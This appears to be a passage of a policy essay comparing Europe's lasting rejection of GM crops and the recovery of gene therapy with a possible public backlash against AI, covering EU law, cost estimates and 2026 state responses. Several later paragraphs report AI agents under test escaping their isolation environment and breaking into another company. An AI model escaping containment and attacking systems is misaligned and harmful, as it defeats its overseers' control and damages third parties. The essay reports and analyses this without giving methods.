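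The ruling came too late to end the moratorium, because approvals had resumed two years earlier. According to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO, the panel told the EU to correct the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The WTO (2010) recorded that the EU had authorised 34 GMOs between the panel's creation and December 2010, but the United States complained that the EU had approved none since that August. Almost all of these authorisations were for imports. The ruling may have encouraged the Commission to keep approving imports, but it did little for anyone who wanted to grow GM crops in Europe.

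### What Europe grows and what it imports

The only GM crop grown commercially in the EU today is MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. The Commission also approved Amflora, a GM potato for industrial starch, in 2010. Its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States.

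In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops and passed a law that let a country opt out of growing an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or the effect on its economy, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Nineteen of the 28 members at the time opted out for all or part of their territory. The law gave countries that had relied on weak scientific arguments for their bans a lawful way to keep GM crops out.

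Spain and Portugal grow nearly all of the EU's GM maize. They planted about 120,000 hectares in 2018 and about 50,000 in 2023. American farmers plant more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year, well over a thousand times the EU total.

Europeans avoid GM products far less than these figures suggest. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM, to feed farm animals. Its GM labelling rules do not cover meat, milk or eggs from those animals, or cheese made with the enzyme chymosin from GM microbes. A shopper who would refuse a GM tomato may therefore eat food produced with GM crops or microbes every day.

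Europe accepted GM medicines with much less argument. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) gives the example of human insulin for diabetics, made by GM microorganisms, to show how the same methods succeeded in medicine. Insulin had an obvious benefit for patients, and their doctors prescribed it, while shoppers had no such reason to accept even a small or doubtful risk from GM soya. Europe mainly rejected the growing of GM crops and the sale of food labelled as GM, and was much less consistent about genetic engineering in general.

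### The cost of the halt and the case for it

Most estimates of the cost come from people with an interest in the answer. American officials and maize growers, who were pressing for a trade case at the time, put lost sales to Europe at about $300 million a year. Part of that loss arose because American farmers grew varieties the EU had not approved and did not keep them separate from the rest of the harvest. The loss also fell on American exporters, not on Europeans.

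In 2011, agricultural researchers at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more each year if they could grow GM crops wherever these offered an advantage. That is small compared with the tens of billions of euros that the EU spends on farm subsidies each year. The gain also depends on finding buyers, which was far from certain after the supermarkets had withdrawn GM products. The estimate leaves out crops that nobody developed because companies had moved their research elsewhere. This could be the largest loss from the backlash, and it is the hardest to measure.

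There is also a serious argument that Europe was entitled to be cautious even if the crops were safe. In *European Communities*, a 2009 legal analysis, Howse and Horn criticise the WTO panel without taking a side on GM crops. They argue that people choose food partly for ethical or spiritual reasons, and that science cannot settle such choices. They also say the public had reason to distrust the companies selling GM seed, which held much of the information regulators needed and had an interest in playing down the risks. The public had already seen the harm this could do in the case of tobacco. On this view, Europeans could reject GM food without first proving it harmful.

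Howse and Horn also argue that some national bans reflected a reassessment of the science as well as public anxiety. Other scientists had questioned whether the EU's original assessments covered all the relevant risks, and the panel could have given that disagreement more weight. But they concede that doing so would have been hard in this case, because the EU was in effect asking the panel to side against the EU's own regulators.

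The argument from democracy is good, but it fits the 2015 law much better than the moratorium. Elected governments announced their plans and reasons in 1999, and most of their voters probably agreed. But the EU then spent years denying that a moratorium existed while officials kept asking applicants for more data. Companies had no decision to appeal, and voters in countries that wanted GM crops had nobody to hold responsible. An open vote to keep GM crops out for a fixed period would have been easier to defend.

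### The 2026 rules for gene editing

Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR have reopened the question, because they can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such tools fell under the GMO law. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the law was unsuited to these plants, and it proposed separate rules in July 2023.

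The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the adoption of the new rules on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. As of December 2026, a gene-edited plant therefore still needs the same approval as any other GMO.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within set limits on the number and size of the genetic changes. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. Its seed must be labelled, but food made from it need not be. Category 2 covers the rest,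 which still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label. Any country may ban farmers from growing Category 2 plants.

The regulation keeps transgenic plants, the kind Europeans rejected in the 1990s, under the old law. These plants carry genes from species they could not breed with, and according to the preamble, there is "no indication" that the law needs changing for them. The regulation also excludes gene-edited plants from category 1 if breeders meant them to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that made the first GM crops commercially successful. Organic farmers may not use even category 1 plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count the organic ban among the reform's remaining limits, along with disputes over patents and the lack of any similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

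The rules are best understood as a recovery for plant genetics but not for GM crops. The EU agreed to treat some engineered plants as equivalent to ordinary ones, so breeders will be able to sell them in Europe without going through the GMO system, which would have been hard to imagine in 1999. The EU left its restrictions on older GM crops alone. Opponents largely agree with this reading. GMWatch's *Review 606*, a campaigners' bulletin from October 2026, acknowledges that the industry won its case on newer methods but says the industry has not been able to reverse the restrictions on existing GMOs.

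Even this limited change came close to failing. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it in April, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). A qualified majority now requires support from countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The nine countries together have about a third of the population, so one more medium-sized country could have blocked the rules.

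Opinion has shifted in some unexpected places, including Hungary, whose constitution protects GMO-free farming. Members of the European Parliament from Tisza, the governing party, voted for the new rules in June. D&T's *NGOs Call on Gov't to Keep Agriculture GMO-Free* (2026) reports that environmental groups were surprised and asked the government to confirm that it still supported GMO-free farming.

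Slovakia has challenged the regulation in court. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence for the assurance that people had nothing to worry about, according to TASR's *PM Fico* (2026). GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU's courts published the Slovak case on 23 September 2026, along with a separate case brought by German organic plant breeders and others. Neither lawsuit automatically suspends the regulation, but a judge could annul it before or after it begins to apply in 2028.

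## What makes a backlash last, and how far AI is similar

Gene therapy recovered in most of the world, while most of Europe still grows no GM crops. The two backlashes differed in almost every way that might explain this.

| | Gene therapy after 1999 | GM crops in Europe after 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Jesse Gelsinger's death, then leukaemia in children treated for SCID | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep and the first shipments of GM soya |
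| Who imposed restraint | The FDA, the University of Pennsylvania, and wary scientists and funders | Five governments, a Commission unwilling to overrule them, and supermarkets |
| Scope | Particular trials and, for about three months in 2003, one class of American trials | All new EU approvals, and later mainly cultivation |
| Length | Five to ten years of poor reputation, though trials continued | More than five years without approvals; cultivation is still rare |
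| What lifted it | Safer vectors, successful treatments and demand from patients' families | New EU rules on labelling and traceability, after which the Commission approved imports |
| What remained | Closer oversight and holds on individual therapies | National opt-outs and the GMO law, with an exemption for some gene-edited plants from 2028 |

### Depth, reach and duration

The benefit lost to a backlash is roughly the fraction by which it cuts a technology's use, times the share of the world market it affects, times the number of years it lasts. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate either case. If a backlash cuts worldwide use by 30% for 10 years, the loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3 years' worth of the technology's worldwide benefit. If a region with a fifth of the market cuts its use by 99% for 25 years while use elsewhere is unchanged, the loss is 0.99 × 0.2 × 25, or about 5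 years' worth. The regional loss exceeds the total loss from the worldwide backlash after about 15 years.

This assumes that the benefit would have been the same every year, but later years matter more when a technology is growing. If the benefit would otherwise have doubled every five years, the worldwide slump removes about 6.5 years' worth of benefit at the starting level, and the regional ban removes about 44. The calculation leaves out any harm that restraint prevents and any slowing of research, which would also hurt users outside the region. Still, it suggests that a short worldwide scare about AI could sacrifice less benefit than a quiet restriction that one large region never lifts.

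### Benefits, substitutes and faults that can be fixed

Patients' families supported gene therapy, while GM soya offered European shoppers almost no benefit. AI is closer to gene therapy in this respect, because many people use it and would miss it. But people who use AI can still dislike it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that most American adults under 30 use chatbots, yet 55% of them are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 39% in 2024. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots help it.

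Whether a backlash lasts also depends on which part of AI it targets. People would probably resist losing a chatbot they already use. They have less reason to resist a halt in training new models, because the existing ones would keep working. Data centres are even harder to defend, since their neighbours put up with the noise and the demand for water and power while most of the users live elsewhere.

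GM food was easy to reject because supermarkets could find other suppliers, whereas a family whose child had a fatal inherited disease often had no alternative to gene therapy. Customers who are angry with one AI company can switch to another, so a single developer could suffer badly while total AI use hardly fell. Avoiding AI altogether is much harder because it is built into many products, some of them free, and a business that gave it up might have to go back to slower ways of working.

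Researchers could also work on gene therapy's faults, for example by finding safer vectors. But laboratory results could not satisfy opponents of GM crops who thought it wrong to move genes between species or who distrusted the companies selling the seed.

AI has both kinds of problem. A company can fix a test environment that fails to contain AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but it can't fix worries about jobs in the same way. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Better AI would make that fear more reasonable. Whether companies can reliably control their most capable systems is still an open technical question, and may determine which of the two histories AI follows.

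### Who can block approval, and who takes the blame

A restriction probably lasts longer when several bodies must agree to end it. A minority of EU governments could delay GM crops, while American gene therapy researchers mainly had to satisfy the FDA, which could lift a hold once it had the evidence it wanted.

American federal law does not require companies to get approval before releasing an AI model, so opponents have no approval to block. Data centres do need permits, often from both state and local authorities. It now looks less certain than it did in 2023 that strict rules in California would send data centres to Texas. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the conservative governor of Texas has ordered data centres to protect the electricity grid, save water and cover their own costs. Texas still allows them to be built, subject to these conditions.

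Regulators may also prolong a backlash because they take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, and hardly anyone complains about a good thing that never arrived. Rick Korzekwa makes this argument in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), a summary of case studies by a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Korzekwa thinks this helps explain how regulators could hold back technologies worth many billions of dollars.

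Gene therapy is a partial exception, because families waiting for a treatment do complain when a regulator refuses it. But the people who would gain most from a future AI system usually don't know it. Korzekwa saw no particular reason for blame to work differently with AI, but was unsure whether AI regulators would face the same incentives. In the United States, the question of regulators' incentives is still hypothetical, because Congress has not created a regulator with the power to approve models.

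### Whether lost use stops improvement

Restricting a technology can make it worse as well as less common. According to Korzekwa, each doubling of nuclear capacity at first cut the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power then stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build it. Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, has a similar problem. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but the lack of experiments makes its safety hard to show.

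Gene therapy and GM crops both improved while they were unpopular, because researchers kept running trials and farmers outside Europe kept growing the crops. AI could improve with even less public use. Korzekwa suspected in 2023, while very uncertain, that developers could advance towards dangerous systems with little deployment. The agents that attacked another company in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. A backlash against consumer products might therefore remove many of AI's benefits some time before it slowed the riskiest research, although lost sales would eventually leave companies with less to spend on that research.

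Heninger expects restraint to last longer than many people in AI assume. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues that regulation can stop progress in one industry for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on, as happened when the US nearly stopped building nuclear plants. Places that are good at innovation are hard to build, so a research community destroyed in one country usually doesn't reappear in another. Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely and that a finished system is easy to copy. But at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, which gives governments something to regulate.

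### Whether anyone was really tempted

All these comparisons depend on whether people gave up something they could have profited from. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt the case studies. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, but no company could capture most of that value. A Covid-19 vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more. Korzekwa could not say whether the incentive across the cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

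GM crops are a better test in this respect, because Monsanto and its competitors could sell the seed and lost business in Europe. AI is a harder test than any of them. Korzekwa expected companies to capture its value more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that they believed they could. The sums are now far larger. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic alone reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, although it still made an operating loss. Heninger wrote in 2023 that politicians could not easily tell AI's promises from the hype around other technologies, but that is a weaker reason to expect restraint now that customers are paying so much.

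### Which of the older comparisons still hold

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because the weapons states abandoned are much less well known than the ones they built. For example, states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. But Maas concedes that many projects ended because of cost, technical doubts or bureaucratic quarrels. Concern about risk or public pressure was decisive in only a few, and those are the cases that matter for predicting a backlash.

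Maas also warned that AI lacked several features that had helped restrain other technologies. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies were already selling products in 2022 and sell far more now. Control by a single institution also helped restraint, but AI still has many competing developers. Maas thought public aversion, the third feature, was absent or weaker for AI, but public concern has grown since then. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level since.

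In 2023, the European campaign against GM crops looked like an encouraging precedent for AI protest groups such as PauseAI, because it had succeeded with small demonstrations and no proven disaster. But it also had allies in government, while no governing party supported a pause on AI. There had also been no trigger event that plainly turned the public against AI. Even the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did not seem at the time to have changed opinion much. The jump in the American figures makes that doubtful, though a yearly survey can't show what caused the jump.

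Many politicians now oppose some part of AI. Alexander reports that Democrats and Republicans accused each other of supporting data centres during the 2026 American election campaign, and that a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan supported a one-year moratorium on building them. Few of these politicians campaigned about human extinction, so they may not stay allies of people who do.

The AI industry has also gained influence. In 2023, AI companies were plausibly lobbying less hard than biotechnology companies had in the late 1990s. By 2025, technology executives were travelling with President Trump and Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI rules, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). The commentary predicted that public doubts would bring more oversight anyway. This has happened in the states, but Congress has yet to pass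 any of the main bills.

Competition between countries has changed least among the differences between AI and the earlier technologies. A European government could keep out GM maize without fearing that a rival's maize would threaten its security. Many people see AI as a race with China, and Pew Research Center has found that 43% of Americans consider their country's leadership in AI extremely or very important. A restriction is harder to keep when its opponents can argue that it helps a rival country.

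### How governments responded to AI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. The incident was a warning shot, because AI caused it and agents with the same abilities could do much more damage to a hospital or a power grid.

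The first official responses were narrow. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states had jointly demanded an explanation. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could run them safely. This demand has much the same aim as a clinical hold, but a letter from several states, unlike an FDA order, can't force a company to stop. Alabama then subpoenaed documents.

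California went further in November by suing OpenAI. The state wants a judge to change how the company works and make it give up any profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That defense may help OpenAI in court, but it also supports restricting the other labs. In 2000, investigators who began with one gene therapy trial soon found poor reporting in many others, and the new rules applied to everyone.

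Congress has considered broader measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Meanwhile, companies have kept releasing models, and OpenAI was offering the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The break-in has so far had less effect on OpenAI's main business than Gelsinger's death had on the institute that treated him.

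The response to driverless cars was equally limited. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a freeway construction closure, but it did not restrict the rest of the service. The company paused its freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune report from that month, notes that the cars were still operating on city streets.

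New York's pause on data centres is the nearest American equivalent to the GM halt. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) recounts how Governor Kathy Hochul rejected a "flat-out moratorium" in May, announced a pause in July and then made it central to her re-election campaign. The order delays new construction by up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

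The order is narrower than that in some ways. It suspends certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Applications that officials had already declared complete can go ahead, local permits are unaffected, and centres used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing are exempt. But the order sets no deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). The pause ends when a state department finishes a study of the industry's environmental effects.

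The GM halt was also meant to last only until new rules were ready, which took years. New York's pause should be easier to end, because one state government controls it and a minority of other governments can't prolong it. Stricter rules could also replace it. In June the state legislature passed a bill with rules that begin at 1 megawatt, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that strict data-centre legislation was on its way to the governor.

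The July break-in did not cause this pause. Hochul signed the order on 14 July, a week before OpenAI announced the incident, and McClain and Park's survey took place in June. Much of the opposition to data centres is also about electricity and water. In a July Fox News poll that Alexander discusses, 70% of respondents opposed data centres, and opponents mentioned energy and water far more often than a dislike of AI. These complaints are easier to meet than a moral objection, since a state can make companies pay for new power supplies, as New York is considering. But a dispute about electricity bills could still restrict AI's computing power, whether or not the people involved care about AI, just as mad cow disease helped keep GM crops out of Europe even though it had nothing to do with them.

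### Objections to the comparison

Gene therapy and GM food were chosen because they are famous, so they are weak evidence about technologies in general. Gene therapy had grateful users, few substitutes and faults that researchers could fix, while GM food had none of these advantages and also faced a minority veto. Because the two cases differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from their histories which difference mattered most.

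Europe's acceptance of GM insulin suggests that an obvious benefit can overcome a dislike of genetic engineering, but people may also accept it because it is made in factories and nobody fears that it will spread to a neighbour's field. Nuclear power suggests that a benefit to users is not enough, since opposition has lasted for decades even though everyone uses electricity. That may be because other power stations supply the same thing. A fair test would need a list of technologies that researchers chose before they knew how each backlash had ended, and no such list exists for the causes discussed here.

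An AI accident might also be far larger than anything in the two main cases. Korzekwa observes that the risk from most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. A single powerful AI system, however, might endanger the whole world. In that case, restraint that worked as well as nuclear regulation would not be enough, and a catastrophe might leave no industry, or even no society, to recover.

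An AI disaster that killed thousands of people but left society intact would be closer to Chernobyl. Much of the public took that accident as a reason to abandon nuclear power, although it was also a good argument for designing reactors more responsibly. Opponents still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events keep opposition alive or only give opponents a memorable example. Nuclear power is probably a better guide to an AI accident of that size than gene therapy or GM crops.
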